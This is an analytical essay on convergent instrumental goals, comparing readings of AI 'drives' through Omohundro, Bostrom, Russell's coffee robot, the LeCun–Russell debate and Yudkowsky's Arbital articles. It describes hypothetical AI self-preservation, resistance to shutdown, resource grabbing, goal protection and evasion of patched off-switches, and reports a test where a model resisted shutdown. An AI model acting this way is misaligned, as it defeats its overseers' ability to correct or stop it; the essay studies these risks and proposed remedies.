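# Convergent instrumental goals: drives, proxies or predicted correlates of optimisation

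## The list of goals and three ways to read it

A convergent instrumental goal is something that would help an agent (a system that acts to bring about some result) achieve almost any other goal. The usual example is staying in operation, because a program that trades shares and a program that plays chess would both achieve less if someone switched them off. Since 2008, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that sufficiently capable systems will tend to pursue a short list of such goals, whatever purpose their designers intended. They argue that this could bring even a system with a harmless purpose into conflict with people.

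Writers agree more on which goals belong on the list than on how to interpret them. Self-preservation, for example, might be a motive inside the machine, a habit learned in training, or no more than behaviour that an outsider can predict because it is useful for so many ends.

### Two versions of the list

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering the topic and gave his own list of five goals. Some of the matches below are approximate.

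| Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Protecting the utility function from modification and the measurement of utility from corruption | Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) |
| Modelling one's own operation and improving oneself | Cognitive enhancement |
| Clarifying one's goals and approximating rational economic behaviour | No separate item |
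| Using resources efficiently | Technological perfection |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition |

Omohundro and Bostrom disagree on the fourth row. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies from their preferences, since other agents could exploit them. Bostrom granted that a clever bookmaker can drain money from someone with incoherent beliefs, but he saw no strong general reason to remove every incoherence. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmakers, or that refuses all bets, loses little by staying incoherent and saves the effort of correcting itself.

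Omohundro and Bostrom also differ on what an agent would try to preserve. Omohundro's standard case is a chess robot that resists being unplugged. Bostrom pointed out that software can move between bodies and make exact copies of itself, so the survival of one particular machine may matter little to it. Because the survival of its goals matters more, he ranked goal-content integrity as in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation. Both writers allowed exceptions even to goal-content integrity. For instance, an agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises or believe its threats.

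Self-preservation, goal preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition appear in both versions, and these four make up the list as writers usually give it.

### Goals, optimisation and intelligence

Suppose an office robot's only order is to bring a cup of coffee to a certain desk. Coffee on the desk is its final goal, which it pursues as an end in itself. Opening the kitchen door is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because the coffee is on the other side.

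Most instrumental goals help only with particular final goals in particular situations. Bostrom called an instrumental value convergent when attaining it would raise the agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. This forecast does not follow from usefulness alone, because an agent can fail to notice what would help it. Bostrom's answer was that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has.

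A utility function assigns each outcome a number that shows how strongly an agent favours it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that a robot that should play both chess and checkers needs something like this, because it must weigh one game against the other whenever it acts. In machine learning, a reward function similarly scores the states a system reaches or the steps it takes.

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The robot's policy might be to push at the kitchen door, but to wait if someone is coming through.

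Optimisation means selecting actions or plans because they score highly on some measure of outcomes. A training process can select a policy because that policy earned reward, and a finished agent can select a plan because it predicts a good result. A system selected by training does not necessarily select its own plans this way.

The orthogonality thesis, also Bostrom's, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant planner could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. If he is right, we can infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence, and convergence becomes an attractive way to forecast its behaviour without knowing those goals.

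### Drive, proxy, predicted correlate

Omohundro called the goals on the list "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This weak sense of the word concerns what to expect from a machine by default and leaves open what goes on inside it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the case for self-protection to a conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none when it is off, then it should try to stay on.

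The everyday word "drive" implies more than that. In the strong sense, a drive is a motive that pushes an agent towards something even when it does not help with the agent's other goals, as hunger pushes a person to eat whether or not the meal serves any plan. Omohundro's talk encouraged this stronger reading by comparing the chess robot to a human sociopath with an obsession. Bostrom avoided the word for this reason. He observed that nobody would normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, even though filing taxes averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want.

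One kind of proxy is a learned proxy, something that an agent has come to value for itself because it accompanied reward during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a small experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so every key was useful. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, but the agent kept collecting keys even though most of them no longer opened anything. It behaved as if it valued keys for themselves, when they had only been a means to reward. The experiment used a toy environment, and it gives more direct evidence about the agent's behaviour than about its values. In principle, a system could come to value self-preservation or resource acquisition in the same way.

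An indicator, by contrast, is an observable behaviour that evaluators use as a sign of something they cannot observe directly, such as a harmful goal. An evaluator uses self-preservation as an indicator when they record that a system tried to avoid shutdown and worry about what other goals it may have.

A predicted correlate is behaviour that an observer expects of capable optimisers because it helps with most goals, not because the agent has a separate motive for it. For example, an observer can predict that drivers on a long motorway journey will stop for fuel without supposing that they want fuel for its own sake. The weak sense of drive is similar and often leads to the same predictions, but it also claims that nearly all advanced systems will have the tendency unless someone counteracts it. A predicted correlate is expected only in situations where the behaviour is useful.

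### The coffee robot in three situations

The robot comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" appears on the slides of Russell (2017). He stated the idea more exactly in a 2019 public exchange with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell's model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states, and rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human may, with some probability, switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell argued that the best policy includes pressing the button, however small the probability of being switched off, although nobody has given the robot a survival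 instinct.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers, and *c* is the value the robot loses by preventing this. The robot's expected value is 1 − *c* if it prevents the switch-off and 1 − *p* if it does nothing, so prevention is better whenever *p* is greater than *c*. Russell's model in effect sets *c* to zero, so any risk of being switched off makes prevention better.

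Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have many other ways to protect its switch. Russell replied that he had only stated what is optimal in his model, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is itself one of the outcomes to avoid. Russell is right about the model. Zador's point concerns how large *c* is in a real office, and therefore whether the robot would do anything as drastic as the model suggests, but the robot would still have a reason to resist.

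Now suppose that the coffee is already on the desk. LeCun argued that at this point the robot's "self-preservation instinct disappears" and anyone can turn it off. He is mostly right, because the robot already has its 1 and resisting can't raise its score. If resisting wouldn't lower the score either, the two courses tie, and the calculation doesn't determine which one the robot takes. But the robot still has a reason to resist if it must also fetch coffee tomorrow, because it has a future delivery to protect. Doubt can also give it a reason. Bostrom imagined an agent whose whole goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could still use further resources to check and recheck the count, as long as it had nothing better to do. Similarly, a coffee robot that gives some small chance *q* to having served the wrong desk, and that could correct the mistake, gains by staying on whenever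 *q* exceeds *c*. LeCun's point therefore holds for a single task that the robot treats as certainly finished.

In the last situation, switching the robot off would speed the delivery. The building can run only one robot at a time, a faster one with the same order will start as soon as this one stops, and the reward shrinks with every minute of waiting. A robot that cares only about the coffee does best by being switched off, and it might well press the switch itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with identical goals destroys itself to make way for the stronger. The prediction about the robot assumes that its final goal is for coffee to arrive. If the goal is for this particular robot to bring it, the prediction reverses, so it depends on how the modeller describes the outcome.

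A robot with a strong drive to stay on resists being switched off in all three situations, unless another motive outweighs the drive. If the robot has learned a proxy instead, its response depends on its training history. If it was on during every rewarded delivery and never encountered a switch-off that helped, it may have come to value staying on for its own sake. It could equally have come to value holding a full cup. It would then resist on the way to the desk and in the last situation, where being switched off means giving up the cup, but it would let anyone switch it off once it had let go of the cup.

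| Reading | Switching off would stop the delivery | The coffee is already on the desk | Switching off would speed the delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, weak sense | Resists, unless designers have counteracted the tendency | No resistance for the sake of this task | No resistance, on Omohundro's conditional version |
| Drive, strong sense | Resists | Resists | Resists, at the coffee's expense |
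| Learned proxy | Resists, if training tied reward to running or to something that requires it | May resist, depending on training | May resist, depending on training |
| Predicted correlate | Resists if the risk exceeds the cost | No reason to resist, apart from doubt or further orders | Accepts the switch-off or brings it about |
| Indicator (what an evaluator may infer from resistance) | Little, since a harmless coffee goal explains it | Probably a further goal, or doubt about the delivery | Probably a motive separate from the coffee |

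### What depends on the reading

All three readings allow that a robot might resist being switched off in the middle of a delivery, so showing that it protects its switch then cannot settle which reading is correct. The case in the last column separates the readings at least partly, because there staying on conflicts with the task. A useful test changes whether staying on helps with the task and holds everything else fixed.

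Russell and LeCun disagree partly because the readings get confused. LeCun had told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger or self-preservation, because nobody would build them in. Russell called this "simply and mathematically false". LeCun was denying a drive in the strong sense, while Russell was asserting a predicted correlate, and both claims can be true of the same machine. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* says, with some justification, that "confusion hangs thick in the air" in the exchange. LeCun also held that instrumental subgoals affect behaviour much less than hardwired objectives do, and he cited the orangutan, a non-social animal that shows no urge to dominate. That may be true of animals, but in the coffee example an instrumental goal has no fixed strength. Preventing the switch-off is worth exactly *p*, the probability of the switch-off,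 times the value of the coffee, so it ranges from almost nothing when the switch-off is unlikely to nearly the full value of the coffee when it is almost certain.

Forecasts also depend on the reading. If self-preservation is a strong drive, we can expect the robot to resist without knowing what it is doing that day. If it is a predicted correlate, we need to know the robot's goal, its situation and the disadvantages of resisting. If it is a learned proxy, we need to look at the training record.

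The remedies differ even more. If resistance is a predicted correlate, designers can address the reasons that make it worthwhile. LeCun proposed adding safeguard terms to the objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a different remedy, making the robot uncertain about its objective, in a game where the robot can disable its own off switch before a human uses it. A robot that treats its reward function as certain has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure how much the outcome is worth, and that treats the human's decision as evidence of its value, has a reason to leave the switch working.

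Neither remedy is sure to work on a learned proxy. A robot that values staying on for its own sake may keep resisting shutdown after its designers have corrected its orders about coffee. The more direct treatment is training in which staying on is not reliably rewarded. Making the robot more capable could do harm. Ngo and colleagues point out that when an agent plans towards the wrong goal, a more accurate model of the world can make it better at pursuing that goal, which for this robot would mean getting better at staying on.

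## The case for calling them drives

The argument for the word "drive" starts from a broad notion of an intelligent system. Omohundro included any system that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He then considered what such a system would do once it was powerful enough to alter its own hardware and software. His main example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players.

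### The chess robot, step by step

The robot can win more games by improving itself. A faster search algorithm has to be developed only once and then helps in every later game, so it can be worth more than almost anything else the robot could do. But a careless change could do equally lasting damage by altering the robot's goals. The robot therefore has a reason to study its design closely before changing it, and to establish exactly what its goals are, since its designers may have left them implicit in complicated code. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by locking the robot out of its code or giving it a revulsion to changing itself. The robot could build a second machine to run the better program, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that.

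Omohundro next considered whether the robot's preferences are consistent. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, she will pay to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. She has then paid three fares to end up where she started, and her preferences would lead her to repeat the trip. Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem from economics. By his account, an agent can avoid such losses only if it behaves as though it gave each outcome *o* a utility *U(o)*, estimated the probability *P(o | a)* of that outcome after each action *a*, and chose the action with the highest expected utility, Σ *P(o | a)* × *U(o)*. Business rivals and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that someone is currently exploiting. He expected a self-improving machine to remove the others too, provided the repair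 did not take too many resources.

This is the weakest step. Bostrom suggests that an agent may lose little by staying incoherent, and *AI prediction case study 5* raises a second doubt. An agent that maximises a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out. An agent that understands itself poorly might write down its values incompletely and lose the rest for good, so it could reasonably decide that converting itself into a utility maximiser is too dangerous. People with inconsistent preferences may overpay for extended warranties, but they manage without being ruined. The chess robot avoids this difficulty because its designers gave it a utility function, but many systems will not start with one.

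Once the robot has a utility function, it has a reason to protect that function, because it judges any proposed change by its present goal. If a change made it care about checkers too, it would play less chess. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions, such as an agent that has to delete part of its utility function because it takes up too much space. He also warned that the details of the function matter. A robot rewarded for a high number in the register that counts wins can increase the number without playing, but it gains nothing from this if the function rewards actual wins.

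Self-protection and resource acquisition follow more directly from the robot's goal of winning at chess. The robot can't win if it is unplugged. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that a robot that expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to kill the owner, since its utility function doesn't penalise murder. It could also store copies of itself in several places to reduce the harm from losing one. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. These conclusions don't depend on the doubtful claim that agents will make their preferences consistent. They require a goal that extends into the future, a robot that can foresee the effects of being unplugged or lacking resources, and ways of acting on what it foresees.

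### A default with a price

Omohundro qualified this argument in two ways. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He also thought of them as economic pressures, so a system can act against them but will do worse if it does.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two qualifications fit together. Suppose the robot expects to win 10 games a day for another 1,000 days, and its owner plans to unplug it after 100. If the robot allows this, it loses 9,000 wins. If blocking the plug would take time and equipment that could have won it 500 games, the robot still gains 8,500 wins by blocking it. Suppose its designers then add a term to the utility function that deducts the equivalent of 10,000 wins for interfering with the plug. The robot now does better by leaving the plug alone, so the designers have counteracted the drive, but only by outweighing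 it. If the robot had 2,000 days ahead of it, it would lose 19,000 wins by being unplugged, and the same deduction would be too small.

This is a drive only in the weak sense. Its strength comes entirely from the chess that would be lost if the robot did not survive, so it disappears when none would be lost. Omohundro accepted this consequence. He thought a robot whose goal was good chess played by any system anywhere would usually protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment than of anyone else's. But he expected it to sacrifice itself willingly if it became convinced that another system was just as committed and could make better use of its resources. A strong drive to survive would make it reluctant to do so.

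The best reason to call them drives is that designers then know what will happen if they do nothing. An engineer who hears that a chess robot has a drive to stay on knows that the design needs something to oppose that drive, and that a quick patch may not be enough. If told only that staying on would be useful to the robot, the engineer might conclude that there is nothing to fix. Omohundro imagined designers who stop the robot robbing people at cash machines by making it dislike being within ten feet of one. The robot still has a use for the money, so it might stand just outside the limit and rob people there. Omohundro therefore wanted designers to give such systems cooperative goals, and he also wanted laws and enforcement.

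*AI prediction case study 5* defends the argument on similar grounds, as useful even if it turns out to be an idealisation. Economists use supply and demand curves to describe simplified people, and designers could use Omohundro's chess robot in the same way, as a standard case, and would have to explain how their own system differs from it. But the paper also separates two claims that the word "drive" combines. It considers it nearly certain that an AI of no special design *could* develop these tendencies, but holds that further assumptions are needed to show that it very likely *would*. Omohundro commits himself to the second claim by calling the tendencies a default, but the chess robot alone supports only the first.

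### What else the word suggests

Bostrom granted that "AI drive" is short and evocative, but objected that it suggests instrumental goals affect a machine's decisions as psychological drives affect a person's, through a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. A chess robot that leaves its plug alone because of the 10,000-win deduction has compared two totals and chosen the higher one. It has no impulse to resist, much as people file tax returns without acting on an impulse.

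Omohundro's wording made the misreading easy. He wrote in 2013 that the drives are "like human or animal drives" because a system will act on them unless something contradicts them. The comparison is partly accurate, because hunger also affects behaviour by default. But nothing in his argument implies that the robot would have a motive that persists, as hunger can, even when it serves none of the robot's plans.

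In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) proposed replacing the word "drives" with "unintended instrumental actions". He thought it especially important not to imagine drives that are independent of an agent's utility function and in conflict with it. An agent that maximises utility will spy on people or lie to them only if doing so raises its expected utility. Hibbard's phrase avoids the strong sense of "drives" but loses some of the warning, because designers can prevent one action, as in the cash machine example, without removing the reason that will produce the next one.

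### The evolutionary objection

The best-known attack on the idea of AI drives concerns where drives come from. In September 2019 Zador and LeCun published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. They argued that intelligence by itself does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do", and that people associate intelligence with a wish to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. Natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and it gave even the simplest organisms survival instincts. AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

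They supported this with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Since both sexes are highly intelligent, LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is a good argument against assuming that machines will have drives in the strong sense. An urge to survive that operates regardless of an agent's other goals has to come from somewhere, and intelligence alone doesn't produce it. Bostrom would agree, since his orthogonality thesis also implies that intelligence doesn't bring particular final goals. The elephants are less relevant to the weak sense, because they show which motives evolution gave each sex, not what an agent without those motives would do to achieve some other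 goal.

Commenters raised this problem when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. One of them, Elliot Olds, argued that a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because being shut down would interfere with that goal. Russell then gave his coffee example, in which a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. That reason doesn't depend on having ancestors that competed for food. Russell stressed that the example involved no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, so he was already assuming LeCun and Zador's point that a machine has no such instinct unless someone builds it in.

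Omohundro had already answered the objection in 2016, after critics told him that his drives applied only to evolved systems. He said they apply to anything that tries to accomplish something, and listed companies and committees alongside bacteria and insect hives. A company, for example, can fight a takeover because it would end the company's plans, even though the company does not feel fear.

In his other reply to Russell, LeCun accepted more of the argument than his tone suggested. He compared the coffee robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. But brakes explicitly counteract a tendency, so a robot that needs them has a drive in the weak sense. The remaining question is whether people will reliably fit brakes that work.

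LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook's use of clicks as an objective. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which to him showed that people correct bad objectives when problems appear. Russell answered that Facebook had still put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The case supports both of them, but it is an easy one for LeCun because a system that ranks posts could not prevent engineers from changing its objective, whereas Omohundro's argument concerns systems that can. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also took part, suggested that the two sides differed over acceptable risk, and that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but Russell would not.

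### The objection since 2025

Recent versions of the objection focus more on how developers choose among AI systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a desire for domination is typical of systems produced by natural selection. Developers select AI for its usefulness, and on this view the result is closer to the opposite of a selfish animal, a submissive system that flatters its users. The paper warns that such a system may reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs.

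*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that self-preservation goals will emerge mainly because they are useful for achieving almost any other goal, which requires no evolutionary history. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that a system trained to pursue goals competently can show behaviour that looks like self-preservation without anyone having designed it in, given enough awareness of its situation and access to tools. Selecting systems for usefulness doesn't rule this out. Training that rewards mainly the correct final answer may also encourage a system to work around obstacles, even when that means ignoring some of its instructions. Such a system could flatter its users and still obstruct a shutdown that would leave their task unfinished.

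The philosopher Maarten Boudry has developed the evolutionary objection at greatest length. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he argues that the crucial question about any superhuman computer is whether it evolved through natural selection. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven source of selfish creatures that works as well in software as in living things. He also argues that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

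Boudry also challenges the weak sense. In an essay published by Human Progress, he points out that no chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver checkmate, because its goal covers one game or even one move. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post by the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, similarly criticises Omohundro on the grounds that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves its designers told it to search. The post accepts, however, that a program that could also search through actions in the outside world might find the tactics Omohundro described. The objection therefore holds for ordinary chess engines but not for the robot in Omohundro's example, which can foresee being unplugged and act to prevent it.

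For more capable systems, Boudry recommends goals that apply only while the system is running and that remain subject to new instructions. He also suggests setting the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown in any way. If a system truly places no value on what happens after it stops, it gains nothing by staying on, so the drive never arises. The zero-reward rule leaves the benefit of staying on in place and is meant to outweigh it, as the 10,000-win deduction is for the chess robot. A designer who needs that rule is therefore counteracting a drive in Omohundro's sense.

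Boudry expects AIs to develop strong drives if people make them compete without supervision, or if they escape and copy themselves in the wild. He thinks selection would then favour systems that resist being switched off. *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with Friederich, responds to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire instincts for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry compares current AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can select for obedience. The comparison holds only while people control which systems get copied. It also leaves open whether ordinary training, without natural selection, could teach a system to value its own survival.

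## The case for calling them predicted correlates

Whatever training does to a system's motives, an observer may be able to predict that it will avoid shutdown without assuming it has any motive to survive. *Instrumental convergence*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia about AI alignment, makes this case in most detail. The Social Science Research Council catalogues it as Yudkowsky (2025), but that is the date of a copy on the forum LessWrong. He probably wrote it around 2016, since the text describes machine learning "as of 2016". *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, again holds that a superintelligence's final goals are hard to predict but that some of its instrumental goals are not.

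The article begins with explorers who find a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They can't tell whether its builders were making cars or computers. But they can infer that someone built it for a purpose, without assuming that the builders valued cables for their own sake, because nearly any large project needs an efficient way to move energy.

### The formula

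Yudkowsky imagines an agent that compares all the policies open to it and picks the one with the best expected result for its goal:

πₖ = argmax E[Uₖ | π], taken over all π in Π

The letter *k* labels the goal, so U₁ might count paperclips and U₂ diamonds. Π is the set of available policies, and π is any one of them. E[Uₖ | π] is the expected utility of following π, calculated as for the chess robot. "Argmax" gives πₖ, the policy with the highest expected utility.

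Let X be a class of policies within Π, such as all those that acquire more energy. X is convergent if πₖ is in X for most goals *k*. The observer defines this class, and it does not appear in the formula for choosing a policy.

The invented numbers below show how this works for four goals and three policies. Each row has its own units, so only comparisons within a row matter.

| Goal | Use only the energy at hand | Acquire more energy and use it | Acquire more energy and store it |
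|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Number of diamonds | 40 | 500 | 0 |
| Probability that a button stays pressed | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Number of paperclips made without extra energy | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies on the right belong to X. Agents with the first three goals acquire more energy, and the agent with the fourth does not. No agent picks the last column, although storing the energy acquires just as much of it. An agent that valued energy for its own sake might well pick it. Suppose the paperclip maker also received 2 points for every unit of energy it still held, and could acquire 1,000 units. It would score 2,000 by storing the energy and 1,000 by using it, so it would make no paperclips. Yudkowsky gives this as a reason not to expect a well-functioning agent to have a separate term for resources, since the agent might hold on to resources when it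 should be turning them into paperclips.

He also sketches a definition of "most goals". He considers all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language, treats each as a utility function, and discards those that would take too long to compute or to search with. A set of policies is convergent if at least 90% of the remaining functions seem to have their best findable policies in that set. He calls the 90% threshold arbitrary, and he relies on intuition rather than running the programs and counting. The result may also depend on the language used to state the goals and policies.

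The forecast is deliberately general. Predicting each of a chess champion's moves would require playing as well as the champion, but anyone can predict that the champion will probably beat a beginner. Yudkowsky thinks observers can similarly predict that a highly capable agent will gather resources, even if they can't predict how. He would bet that, whatever its goal, an agent choosing at the outset between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more would choose to gather more.

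### The plane ticket and the pawn

Plane passengers buy tickets to get somewhere. Someone who thought they bought them because they enjoy buying tickets would predict that a passenger who is offered another ticket will probably buy it. But a woman flying to Lisbon to see her brother has no use for a ticket to Oslo. The enjoyment theory seemed to fit everyone on the plane only because they all needed a ticket for their trip.

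Arbital's other example is a chess program that plays roughly as if it always chose the move most likely to lead to checkmate. In most positions that move keeps its pawns safe, because pawns help to win games. A spectator concludes that the program must have a drive to protect its pawns, since otherwise it would have thrown them away and lost, and therefore predicts that it won't give up a pawn even to achieve checkmate. But if the program has a 60% chance of winning by defending a pawn and a 75% chance by sacrificing it, it will sacrifice the pawn without having to overcome any reluctance.

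In both examples, an agent leaves X whenever its best policy outside X has a higher expected utility than its best policy inside X. An agent that has always chosen policies in X can therefore leave X without any change in what it values.

### Why an instrumental strategy is not a kind of value

Yudkowsky thinks people who add a survival drive to an agent have made what programmers call a type error, like adding a date to a name. His earlier essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses a simple decision system to explain the difference between terminal (final) values and instrumental ones. The system has a list of outcomes, such as a sister living or dying, and a list of actions, such as giving her penicillin or not. It also has a utility function over the outcomes and a probability for each outcome given each action.

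Suppose a patient's survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0, and penicillin would raise her chance of surviving from 40% to 90%. Giving penicillin then has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.4 for doing nothing, even though the utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself. If a test shows that she is severely allergic and the drug would cut her chance to 20%, the expected utility of giving it drops to 0.2, while the utility of her survival is still 1.

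An instrumental value is therefore calculated from an agent's final values and beliefs, and it lasts only as long as those beliefs do. Arbital similarly treats "acquire resources" as a feature of policies, whereas a utility function scores outcomes. Yudkowsky's example is the advice to think about technology early, so that each invention can be used for longer. This advice is useful to most agents, but nobody would consider it the purpose of life. Agreement on such a strategy is therefore no evidence that agents agree on what is worth having, and it doesn't make the strategy good.

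The distinction is clear in the model but less clear in an agent with limited time. Few people list everything they might buy before deciding whether to accept money. They just treat money as good. Money is still an instrumental value for them if they would stop wanting it once they learned it had become worthless. If they kept collecting it anyway, treating it as good would have changed from a shortcut into something that works like a final value.

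### A default with exceptions

Yudkowsky claims only that the vast majority of possible goals lead to the convergent strategies by default. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors won't build superconducting cables. A man who treasures a particular oak tree won't cut it down for timber, and it makes no difference to him that most other goals he might have had would favour cutting it down.

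According to Arbital's account of resource acquisition, an agent would use all the energy it could get if, for every plan, there were a slightly better plan that used one more joule. Even modest-sounding goals can meet this condition. For example, an agent that wants a button to stay pressed could use up another star to fortify it, raising the probability that it stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999. Yudkowsky thinks an agent might take only the minimum resources if its goals could be met with bounded effort in a bounded region and its utility function penalised large effects on the world. He expects few utility functions to have both properties unless engineers put them there.

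A claim of convergence also has to compare X with the best alternative, because X can be better than doing nothing without being the best policy. If a traveller badly needs to reach San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a ticket is better than staying at home. But it is not her best policy if someone else sells the ticket for $400.

Yudkowsky uses this test to reject the suggestion that obeying property law is convergent. He supposes that an unopposed superintelligence could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by expanding as fast as possible without regard for people or law. Trading with people would yield more paperclips than doing nothing, but he sees no way for it to yield that many. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the superintelligence is unopposed. The same test could give the opposite result for a weaker system that people could still stop, since trading might well be the better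 policy for it.

Broad classes pass the test more easily than narrow ones. It is hard to think of a better way to make paperclips that involves acquiring no resources, but easy to think of a better way than mining with pickaxes. However, an observer can predict less from a broad class. Similarly, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent but warns that it may be of limited use for prediction, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's final goals can't always say which of its options brings more power.

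An observer can predict that an agent will pursue a convergent strategy only if the agent chooses well and has no special reason to avoid that strategy. Yudkowsky denies that convergence can be used to forecast what any laboratory will build, because engineers might deliberately make agents that avoid such strategies, and might succeed. This leaves open whether convergence is a fact about plans or about agents.

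### Fixing items one at a time

If a behaviour on the list is a predicted correlate, it should stop when it no longer helps the system achieve its goal. A paperclip maximiser would not tear down a working factory for its metal before the factory had made its paperclips. *Why corrigibility is hard and important* quotes testers who saw a model's resistance to shutdown fall to zero when they told it that another model would take over its task.

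While a behaviour still helps, a penalty can outweigh the reason for it but can't remove that reason, as with the chess robot's 10,000-win deduction. In *Instrumental pressure*, Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximiser that could make 1,000 paperclips from the atoms of one human body. Its designers add a penalty of 1,000,000 for killing a human. The penalty stops the killing, but the 1,000 paperclips still count in favour of any plan that would produce them. If the machine could turn a person into 900 paperclips in a way that its designers' definition of killing didn't cover, that plan would be worth 900, so the machine has a reason to look for one.

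Arbital's *Patch resistance* applies this to an off switch:

1. The designers write a shutdown function into the AI's code. Once the AI can modify itself, it deletes the function, because it will achieve more if it keeps running.
2. The designers deduct a million points if the AI deletes or blocks the function. The AI leaves the function alone and writes another that restarts it after each shutdown.
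3. The designers deduct a million points if the AI runs again after a shutdown. The AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off.

In this story the designers correctly block each behaviour they have seen. They fail because the AI still achieves more if something keeps working towards its goal, and it can find another way to arrange that. Removing self-preservation from the list would not help much, since the last step achieves the same end without the AI surviving.

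Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for expecting this. First, the agent must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that when one option is blocked it can find another nearby. Second, it must have too many options for anyone to list all the neighbours of the blocked one. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, because a designer can check every square and confirm that none is a near-substitute for the centre. Third, the designers must lack a complete statement of what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches to recognise a win, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly.

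People behave this way too. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the new law. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an example from early AI, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Changes to the rules acted as patches, and several times Eurisko found a new strategy close to the one they had blocked. This supports the claim about search, but Eurisko was not trying to avoid shutdown, so the example can't show how hard shutdown avoidance is to remove.

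A commenter on Arbital's article accepted most of the reasoning but doubted that it would matter. He thought that a system built to maximise an explicit goal, with penalties added for bad methods, was so obviously unworkable that sensible people would not try to build it. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about whether advanced agents would search a large space for the highest-scoring option. He expected even systems designed to seek human approval to do so eventually. Designers could avoid the problem by choosing another kind of system if the commenter is right, but on Yudkowsky's view it would come back in another form.

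Two approaches might work better than patching behaviours one by one. The post about learning patches raises the question of whether an AI could learn the remaining restrictions from enough examples, without learning to manipulate the people who supply them. *Avert instrumental pressure* proposes looking for a general method that stops the pressure from arising, though none existed when the article appeared. It suggests starting from utility indifference, a design in which the agent expects the same utility whether or not people shut it down. For the paperclip maximiser above, this would mean reducing the 1,000 to zero instead of outweighing it with a larger number.

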